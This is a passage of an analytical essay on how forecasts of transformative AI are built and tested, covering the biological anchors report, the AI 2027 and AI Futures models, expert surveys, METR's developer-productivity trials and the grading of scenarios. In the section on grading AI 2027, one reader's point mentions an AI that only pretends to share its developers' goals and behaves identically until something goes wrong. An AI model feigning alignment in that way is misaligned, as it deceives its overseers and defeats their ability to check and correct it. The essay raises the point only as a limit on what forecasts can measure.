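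Suppose you do find her at home, working on the paper. You can't conclude that it is raining, because she may have decided to work despite good weather. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. A modeller makes it by concluding that a model is true because an observation it predicted occurred. Another model might have predicted the same observation. Before geologists accepted plate tectonics, for instance, the similar animals of Africa and South America seemed to fit the theory of land bridges as well as they fitted continental drift.

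A failed prediction is more informative, but it doesn't reveal which assumption was wrong. If no automated coder exists in 2035, the cause could be the shape of the horizon curve, the threshold, the projected supply of chips or something nobody has considered. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose AI needs 40 more doublings of effective compute and gets four a year. A modeller who thinks it needs 20 and gets two a year will correctly predict that it will take ten years, though both numbers are half the true values. If the modeller then correctly places the next milestone another ten doublings away, the forecast for it will be five years, when the true time is two and a half.

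Some hydrologists tried to validate their models by splitting their data in two, tuning the model to the first part and testing it on the second. Oreskes and colleagues observe that models almost always need more tuning at the second stage, which makes the test part of the fitting. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five later audits, which found that none of the groundwater models had predicted the future accurately. Usually the concepts were wrong or conditions had changed in ways the modellers hadn't foreseen. In several cases the modellers had used records too short to show the full range of conditions. Forecasters who extrapolate from METR's horizon data run the same risk, because the data go back only to 2019.

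By this standard, no one has ever verified a scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues say themselves. The argument is therefore no reason to reject AI models in particular. It also depends on what people mean by "validation". Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some ecologists and other modellers called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others held that a model can only be invalidated.

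Sargent's standard, that a model should be good enough for its purpose, is easier to meet. But Oreskes and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose the purpose and decide how much accuracy is enough. If a model of a waste site is adequate for complying with federal regulations, people can still ask whether the regulations are adequate. Similarly, a model of time horizons could be accurate enough to predict when AI will do month-long software tasks but be the wrong tool for predicting economic transformation.

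One proposal is to describe a model's concepts as confirmed to some degree rather than shown to be correct. Each successful prediction makes it more probable that the concepts are sound, and varied successes raise that probability more than many of the same kind. A forecaster still has to decide how much doubt remains.

### Putting a number on the doubt

Ord and colleagues give a formula for this. Let X be the event in question and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

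P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

A risk report gives only the probability of an event if the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, making it about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

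They add that this correction matters most when the reported probability is extremely low or high. It might change a moderate probability only from 10% to 10.001%. But the correction is that small only if the argument is very probably sound, and few people would say that of a model of transformative AI. The biological anchors report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten. The table shows how that figure changes with the degree of trust in the model. The other numbers are illustrative.

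| Chance that the model is sound | Result if the chance is otherwise 2% | Result if the chance is otherwise 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2% | 13% |
| 70% | 7.6% | 19% |
| 50% | 6% | 25% |

The table shows that doubt about a model can move the forecast earlier or later, though people often treat it only as a reason to expect a later date. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt can move an estimate either way in ordinary cases. They expect it to raise the estimate only when the reported probability is so low that almost any alternative would be higher. For AI, the direction depends on the estimate one would make without the model, which the model itself can't provide.

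They also divide soundness into three parts. T means that the background theories are adequate, M that the model is an adequate application of them, and C that the calculations are correct:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Suppose someone gives the background theory of AI progress an 80% chance of being adequate, the model built on it 60%, and the calculations 90%. The product is 43%. Perfect code would raise it only to 48%, because most of the doubt is about the theory and the model. The 90% isn't too harsh, since Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

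Experts who understand the theory can also get the model wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb knew the physics involved and what was at stake. But when it was tested in 1954, it yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected, because they had neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

A second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. If two models each have a 50% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 25%. AI forecasts are rarely that independent. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* compares its model with a simple extrapolation of AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. That trend reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But both methods fail if growth in investment stops. If there is a 40% chance of a flaw that the two models share,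 and unrelated flaws make up the rest of each model's 50%, the chance that both are flawed is about 42%, so the second model reduces the doubt very little.

Forecasters already make rough corrections of this kind outside their models' equations. With Lifland's settings, the AI 2027 model had a median of December 2028, but he put his own median at 2030 because he suspected unknown problems. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He made a smaller allowance for mistakes in the newer model because the team had tested it better. Kokotajlo put his own forecast a year later than the newer model's.

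### Is computation the right thing to count?

The biological anchors method uses the brain to estimate how much computation transformative AI will need. Yudkowsky argues that this is the wrong quantity, and one of his main examples is a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive.

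Moravec's hardware forecast was therefore very good, but he was wrong about how hardware relates to intelligence. In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Moravec defends his date by noting that even an error of a factor of 1,000 would shift it by only about ten years, giving a range of 2000 to 2020. This sensitivity analysis has the weakness that the second premise describes. Every date in the range depends on the assumption that AI arrives when computers match some estimate of the brain's computing power, so the range leaves out the possibility that this assumption is false.

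Yudkowsky says the date of transformative AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of that knowledge. He thinks forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power, but have no usable graph of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how much computing power AI needs at each level. Careful work on the available computing power can't make up for ignorance of the other two.

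Yudkowsky also compares computation with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He thinks they use computation in equally different ways, and that we fail to notice only because we don't understand how either would use it to think.

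Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned the biological anchors report, replied that computation has evidence in its favour that energy lacks. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation had properties like these. This is the right sort of answer because it supports the concept with observations of AI rather than with the model's own output.

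Karnofsky's other reply was that the report mostly sets a bound. If a project can afford to train AI by a crude and expensive method in a certain year, somebody will probably have done it by then, through that method or a cheaper one. On this view, it doesn't matter much that evolution and engineers work differently. Karnofsky thought engineers could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had, so the total evolution used was still relevant as a rough upper limit.

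Yudkowsky's essay had already questioned whether the crude method would work. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. AI systems have since improved far beyond that point, which counts against his suspicion. However, scale may not explain all of the improvement, because companies also began to train their models much more heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

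The reply about bounds also makes the model less informative. If the calculation gives only a soft upper limit, then transformative AI in 2028 and in 2045 would both be consistent with it, and it can't be used to choose between them. Cotra did offer the result as a rough central estimate. But she moved from an upper limit to a likely date informally, by supposing that the reasons for expecting AI earlier and later than the model's date roughly balanced, and she admitted that she was weighing many different considerations in her head.

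Later events have supported Karnofsky's view of the concept and Yudkowsky's view of its weak point. In his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the report was right to expect AI to improve with scale, and that events have mostly supported the assumptions its contemporaries attacked. The date was wrong largely because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra expected, which falls under the second of Yudkowsky's three factors. Using a quantity that mattered was therefore not enough to produce a good date.

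### A month and a half or ten years?

The AI 2027 forecasters agreed that time horizons were the right thing to extrapolate, but Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland thought it would need ten years. According to titotal, Lifland chose a high figure to allow for the limitations of METR's tests. The two thresholds are 6.3 doublings apart, which would take more than two years at the model's initial rate.

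The model cannot calculate which of the two thresholds is right, because the threshold is one of its inputs. It correctly works out a date from either one. Drawing thresholds at random from the range between them would spread out the dates, but it would not show what a superhuman coder needs.

The forecasters also disagree about what a very long horizon means. METR takes its human times from successful attempts, and Daniel Filan pointed out in his AXRP interview with Lifland that this can give odd results. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person needs an hour. An AI that succeeds at 30% of such tasks would have a 50% horizon of less than an hour, even though it does better than almost everyone.

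Lifland prefers a different definition, in which an AI succeeds only if it works at least as efficiently as a typical expert who is assumed to always finish eventually. His definition and METR's might agree on a two-hour task but differ greatly on a ten-year one, which METR has never measured. A forecaster who extends METR's measurements to a threshold chosen using Lifland's definition would change the variable's meaning partway through.

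As of December 2025, Kokotajlo had not settled what time horizon an automated coder would need. He asked whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years of progress at four months per doubling. Lifland told AXRP that people "disagree wildly" about the required level.

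If AI systems reach an 80% horizon of a month and a half and companies still need their coders, we will know that the lower figure, Jurkovic's threshold, was too low. But the forecast will be much less useful by then, because AI will already be close to the milestone or past it.

Kokotajlo would rather replace the concept of horizons and extrapolate how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. He finds it easier to guess what a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up would mean for research than what a particular horizon would mean. But Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the interview, said that METR was struggling to measure this speed-up because hardly anyone was willing to work without AI for comparison. Horizons may therefore remain in use because people can measure them, whether or not they are the best concept.

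### How corrections moved a date by five years

The AI Futures Project's revised forecast shows how much conceptual mistakes can affect a result. With Lifland's median settings and a superexponential curve, the AI 2027 model put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031, five years later. The old model's exponential version had given September 2028, about three years before the new date, so the developers describe the overall change as three to five years. They break down the five-year difference as follows.

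| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI in research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments as a separate input | 1 year |

The two-year item combines several problems, one of which is that the old model left out diminishing returns, the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. In an extreme example Lifland gave AXRP, an AI that makes research a million times faster would transform the field today but would achieve almost nothing if algorithms were already close to their theoretical limit.

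The growth equation from "How does a formal model turn assumptions into a date?" shows the size of the difference. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and human research effort grows at a steady rate. If AI then permanently doubles total effort, software at first improves twice as fast, but the extra speed gradually fades. Algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would have been without AI, and they improve at the old rate. In the AI 2027 model, the extra speed never faded, so the gain kept growing.

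The old model also overestimated how much AI systems would speed up research before reaching the level of a superhuman coder. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it five times as fast. When effective compute was halfway between today's level and the level needed for a superhuman coder, the developers' method was meant to put the speed-up halfway too, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. That gives √(1.1 × 5), or about 2.3. The newer model gives much lower speed-ups for these intermediate systems. The developers attribute about half of the difference to a bug in the old code and the other half to their choice of a more optimistic method.

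More careful testing might have caught the bug, which was a failure of verification. Leaving out diminishing returns was a conceptual error. The developers say they hadn't realised they were assuming there were none, so they couldn't have assigned that assumption a probability or varied it in the simulations, and every run would have repeated the omission. Davidson's 2023 model included diminishing returns, so comparing the two models' equations could have exposed the problem.

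New observations had much less effect. Horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the developers expected, which accounts for 0.6 years, or about an eighth of the total. The developers say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. Kokotajlo expected that, for at least another year, views on how fast AI will improve after it automates research would also depend more on disputes about how to model the process than on evidence about particular parameters.

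The size of the change also shows that the old model's range of dates was a poor measure of uncertainty. The newer model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old model's median date. The newer model could be wrong too. It still assumes, for example, that data improve in proportion to algorithms, and it leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production. Another correction could move the date again, in either direction.

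### What a written model makes possible

Defenders of formal models can fairly reply that people found these mistakes because somebody had written the models down. titotal could read the AI 2027 code, which was only about 300 lines long. If Lifland and Jurkovic had each just named a year, nobody would have known that their thresholds differed by a factor of 80.

This is a good reason to publish models, but it doesn't contradict the argument, because the critics used knowledge that wasn't in the model. Publication also helps only if people look closely. AI 2027 reports that hundreds of people reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it, and the mistakes remained. The timelines write-up had almost no equations, so readers couldn't easily see what the 10% rule implied. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and examined the code only because the scenario kept spreading.

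In a similar case from physics, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument for a particle collider that Brookhaven National Laboratory had already been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for so long. But people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Ord and colleagues report that a corrected calculation still gave a very low risk. The original safety report had been public, but the gap went unnoticed until outsiders brought an unusual idea to it.

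Oreskes and colleagues think models are most useful for challenging what people already believe, and warn against using one to support a result chosen in advance. AI 2027 came fairly close to this. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates roughly followed Kokotajlo's median from when the team began writing. The timelines model came later, and changing the story to fit it would have been a lot of work, so the model served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The December 2025 model was a better use of modelling because it led its authors to revise dates they had already published.

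A written model can also reveal that two concepts are inconsistent. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match a human brain in 2023 and would be ten billion times more powerful by 2049. A few years later, Yudkowsky asked him why computers would keep improving on the same schedule once machines could do the research thousands of times faster than people. Human researchers produced the past trend, so replacing them with much faster ones should change it. Kurzweil's dates made the conflict easy to see, but they didn't force him to give up either claim. He answered that faster research by AI was what would keep the trend going. A contradiction shows that some assumption has to change, and the modeller can often keep the others by adding a new one.

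Successful predictions provide more positive support, as long as rival concepts would have led people to expect something else. Suppose someone gives a concept a 30% chance of being right, and it implies an 80% chance of some result. If the result occurs, Bayes' theorem raises the concept's probability to 63% if the rivals implied a 20% chance of that result, but only to 33% if they implied a 70% chance. The biological anchors report received the stronger kind of support when AI kept improving with scale, since many of its critics had expected otherwise.

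A correct prediction supports only the concepts used to produce it. If the AI Futures Model correctly predicts time horizons for the next two years, people should trust its horizon curve more. But they will learn almost nothing about whether an automated coder needs a horizon of a month or a century, because the prediction didn't use that threshold.

Informal judgement has the same problem. A forecaster's thinking also relies on concepts, and thinking harder with the same concepts can't show that they are right. Yudkowsky's confidence that computation in the brain is irrelevant depends on a picture of how minds work. He can't confirm that picture by consulting it, just as Moravec couldn't confirm his by recalculating. People do have an advantage over programs because they can drop a concept halfway through a line of thought, as Yudkowsky did when he swapped computation for watts.

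In his December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo doubted both his intuition and his model. His intuition was that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but his model gave a good chance that it would take longer. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later, though he said he didn't trust the model very much either.

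## How can an informal forecast be tested?

Kokotajlo had to choose between an intuition and a model without much trust in either. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein have given a general answer to when an intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitive judgements turned out badly, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were remarkably good. They spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they agreed on most issues, as they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

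Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have learned them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Infections produce early signs, and the nurses had seen many sick infants. People who pick shares have no such signs to learn, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting has the same problem. They cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

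Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone meets these conditions. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling sure. People tend to be confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy. A forecaster who has read five essays that all rely on the same METR chart may therefore feel much surer than after reading one.

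Questions about AI meet the two conditions to very different degrees.

| Question | Regular enough to learn? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What will AI score on an existing benchmark next year? | Often, while the trend lasts | Clear, within a year |
| How much faster does AI make my own work? | Probably | Poor, because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without AI |
| When will AI replace all of a leading company's coders? | Unknown | Once, at the end |
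| When will transformative AI arrive? | Unknown, with no earlier case | Once, at the end |

Practice at short-term forecasts may not improve long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein say that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. Financial and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on their long-term ones, and Kahneman thought their short-term successes made them overconfident about the long term. An AI forecaster who has been right about benchmarks three years in a row could easily become overconfident in the same way.

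### Two dates for nearly the same event

Some forecasts fail a test before the outcome is known, because they contradict each other. The best-known example is the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, which gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for machines outperforming them in every occupation.

Researchers forecast when AI would reach two milestones, "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour". The first arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines the second as the point when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level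 machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later.

The question told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. If they followed these instructions, neither factor explains the difference between the forecasts for jobs and for "every task". But the 774 people who answered the question had first considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of awkward parts of the work that "every task" does not bring to mind, or they may have thought about adoption anyway.

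The same gap had appeared seven years earlier, so it wasn't an accident of one survey. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years, much later than their forecast for machines that could do every task.

An informal forecast can be tested for consistency by asking for it in two ways. For a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked some researchers how likely human-level AI was within a fixed number of years, and others how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability. Answers to both questions are points on the same curve of probability over time. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance within 30 years can't consistently give it 30% within 40. Forecasters can test themselves by answering one version, waiting a week and answering the other.

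If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which from the conflict alone. People sometimes cite the survey as evidence for 2047, but they could cite it for 2116 with equal justification.

Consistency also applies to how forecasts change. A forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year should name an earlier date now, so over a long period revisions should go in both directions. The survey's median for full automation moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116, though ChatGPT came out in between. *AI 2027*'s forecasts have moved in both directions. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had adapted the scenario's models and expected later dates, these forecasts moved towards its own during 2025 and then "snapped back" in early 2026. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a reader's record of the scenario's claims, shows Kokotajlo's median for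 an automated coder moving from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the second of these revisions. Revisions in both directions are a good sign, but when there are only a few, they could also be noise.

### Forecasts that have come due

Testing a forecast's accuracy requires an outcome, and the dates in some forecasts of human-level AI have already passed. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were right that it wouldn't arrive before 2022, but "at least 50 years" is easy to get right because it has no upper limit.

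Many others gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 such predictions, going back to 1950, for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. If people in 1965 and people in 2005 both think AI is about 20 years away, at least one group is badly wrong, and the figure probably reflects the forecasters more than it reflects AI. Twenty years is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that few will check the prediction. This pattern is a reason to distrust a date given without reasons, but it can't show that a particular 20-year forecast is wrong, because one will eventually be right.

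The people in this record mostly made one forecast each, so nobody can tell skill from luck. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a better test. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting all kinds of events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

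| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four questions aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that probably explains all four results. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes this combination of results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', but that calculation assumes independence and so overstates the evidence for the experts. Their advantage is closer to what a single row shows, a factor of between two and four.

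Experts' advantage over superforecasters also disappears on other subjects. Experts expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, or they may have been optimistic about their own field in a period when optimistic forecasts turned out to be more accurate.

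Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because individual errors partly cancel. The median doesn't correct errors that nearly everyone shares, and in 2022 nearly everyone's forecasts about AI were too cautious.

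Some forecasts are still too cautious. The institute's 2026 expert panel forecast that AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and it scored 33%. But forecasts for 2025 were too high in some cases and too low in others. In a survey of predictions for that year, respondents expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of December, and it scored 81%. The same people expected about half the revenue that the leading AI companies actually earned. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI also finds that forecasters overestimated benchmark scores that year, but doubts that forecasters as a group should change their views much as a result.

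### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Forecasters often rely on reports from people who use AI every day. METR tested how good such reports are in a trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI* describes how 16 developers from major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

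The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Even afterwards, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers in METR's trial were competent, and the trial didn't show that their intuitions about software were bad. Developers quickly find out whether their code works, but not how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse, so they never get the feedback that would teach them to judge a speed-up. METR supplied the missing comparison by choosing at random which tasks could be done with AI, but only as an average over many tasks.

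METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In METR's update of February 2026, tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no change. METR calls this very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks, and one said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but only two with AI. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the measured one. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains that people nevertheless shared the result as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

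So by 2026 the best check on developers' beliefs had stopped working well, just as forecasts came to depend on them more. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group adds coding speed-up to its model as a way to predict the automated coder, and prefers it to time horizons. A simplified version is the one-line forecast from the first section, with the speed-up minus one in place of the time horizon:

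months left = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 now, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months from August 2026 and end in May 2028. He chose the 2 after looking at several sources, including METR's follow-up, which implies between 1.04 and 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic's staff, who reported 4 on average. If the staff are right, the date becomes September 2027. If the upper METR figure is right, it becomes May 2029. The forecast therefore shifts by 20 months depending on how much one trusts people's estimates of their own speed, which the 2025 trial found to be wrong.

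The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and points out that a steady exaggeration would distort the growth rate less than the level. But the exaggeration may not be steady, because staff might exaggerate more when they have just started using an exciting new model.

### Grading a story about the future

Scenarios are harder to test than other informal forecasts because they make dozens of claims at once. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had to trade detail against plausibility. If a scenario makes 35 independent claims that are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is 2.5%. Even a good scenario will therefore contain mistakes, and a grader has to assess how many there are and how serious they are.

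In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about AI from 2022 to 2026. Jonny Spicer, who had no part in writing it, picked out 35 predictions for the first three years. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), he scores each one for correctness and difficulty. A difficulty of 1 means the prediction was generally known, and 5 means no existing trend suggested it.

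| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

This is a strong result, especially as some of the successes were specific. Kokotajlo said that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Spicer counted among the most impressive predictions. But the share of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Spicer expected such a decline, since each year of the story builds on the one before. Because of the decline, the record is better evidence of Kokotajlo's skill at forecasting one year ahead than three.

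The grading was fairly loose. Spicer spent about an hour on it, mostly went by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who now works with Kokotajlo. He also had to decide what counted as a prediction. He treated "The hype is building" as a claim about 2022, though it could have been true of almost any year since. The difficulty scores should correct for easy claims like this, but Spicer assigned them in 2025, when it was hard to remember how strange some of the ideas had seemed in 2021. It would have been better to compare the forecast with predictions other well-informed people made in the same month, but few of them wrote any down in that much detail.

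Kokotajlo graded the essay himself in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He admitted that he had been wrong to expect companies to train AI agents by having them play games such as Diplomacy. He also thought he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, but he couldn't say how wrong he had been because his claims didn't include enough numbers.

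His answer about propaganda shows why vague claims are hard to grade. He had predicted a large increase in AI propaganda, with political groups splitting off into separate parts of the internet. He first said he had basically missed this, but later in the conversation he said the effect might be exactly as big as he had predicted without anyone noticing, or it might be negligible. He was being honest about the uncertainty, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. But the prediction hasn't been tested if the same evidence fits both complete success and complete failure.

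A forecaster's friends can also judge a forecast generously. Scott Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in the 2021 essay, then lists exceptions, including its predictions about propaganda.

### How fast is reality compared with AI 2027?

AI 2027 included more numbers, partly so that they could be checked later. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It scored each numerical prediction by pace, where 100% means that reality is on schedule and 50% means that it is moving half as fast as predicted. The overall figure was about 65%.

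That number depends on the averaging method. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the authors considered less important than AI's abilities. They therefore averaged by category, which made their forecast look worse. This counts in favour of their honesty, but readers would have more reason to trust the result if the authors had announced the averaging rule along with the scenario.

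The result of a test also depends on what the forecasters predicted. METR's time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation that matched the scenario, but at 66% of the pace of the mistaken curve on the published graph. Other predictions were clearer. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the way to the predicted level. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

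The strangest score was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters wrote the scenario before METR published its trial, and they overestimated how much AI was already helping. They later lowered that estimate, so by the end of 2025 AI had only reached the level where they had originally thought it started. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the 17% figure for this item mostly reflected this revision, and said he wasn't sure how best to handle it. The pace would look better if measured from the corrected starting point, but the original forecast assumed the wrong one, so it's fair to count some of this as a miss.

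To check descriptions without numbers, the authors quoted their own text and commented on it. They judged most of it to be on pace. They had predicted that AI assistants would impress people but struggle to find many users, which they said "seems correct". They had also expected coding agents to take instructions through workplace chat programs, and judged this right in spirit, though not much of it happened. They admitted that the top American company led by zero to two months, when they had predicted three to nine. They gave themselves little credit for a passage about how companies train AI, because it was already true when they wrote it.

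One reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the scenario's claims about whether AI systems really share their developers' goals. An AI that shares those goals and one that only pretends to could behave identically until something goes wrong. The scenario's ending depends on these claims far more than on revenue.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of its pace, with Kokotajlo using about 75%. The increase from 65% doesn't show that AI had sped up by that much, because the project had also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, among others, and began to score AI's help inside companies separately from its help to the public. The largest error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey chosen to measure this showed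 no increase, and the forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They also called the section on mid-2026 more of a miss, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted.

Outside graders have rated the scenario at least as favourably as its authors did. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from around October 2025, put progress only about a month behind the scenario. FutureSearch had good reason to look for failures, because its own forecasters had predicted slower progress, but a year later it found many of the predictions "scarily close" to reality. So the authors don't seem to have graded themselves too generously. Still, most people who volunteer to grade a scenario do so because they found it interesting, and none of these checks replaces a panel that agreed on its rules before the results came in.

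Kokotajlo uses the grade to forecast that the automated coder will arrive in mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. This assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. But its later chapters depend on AI greatly accelerating AI research, and most of the graded predictions don't measure that. The prediction that comes closest, the speed-up in research, did particularly badly. Someone could therefore accept every grade and still expect the later chapters to happen in 2035 or not at all.

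### Why next year says little about the long run

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had all been worried about extinction, that would have been some reason to worry. The result doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, since 38 questions are not many, but nobody can yet use the tournament to decide whose long-range views to trust.

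Part of the reason is that people who forecast very different dates can agree about next year. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it points out that someone may forecast a late date either because they think scores will rise slowly or because they think high scores mean less than they appear to. Next year's results can count as evidence against only the first of these views.

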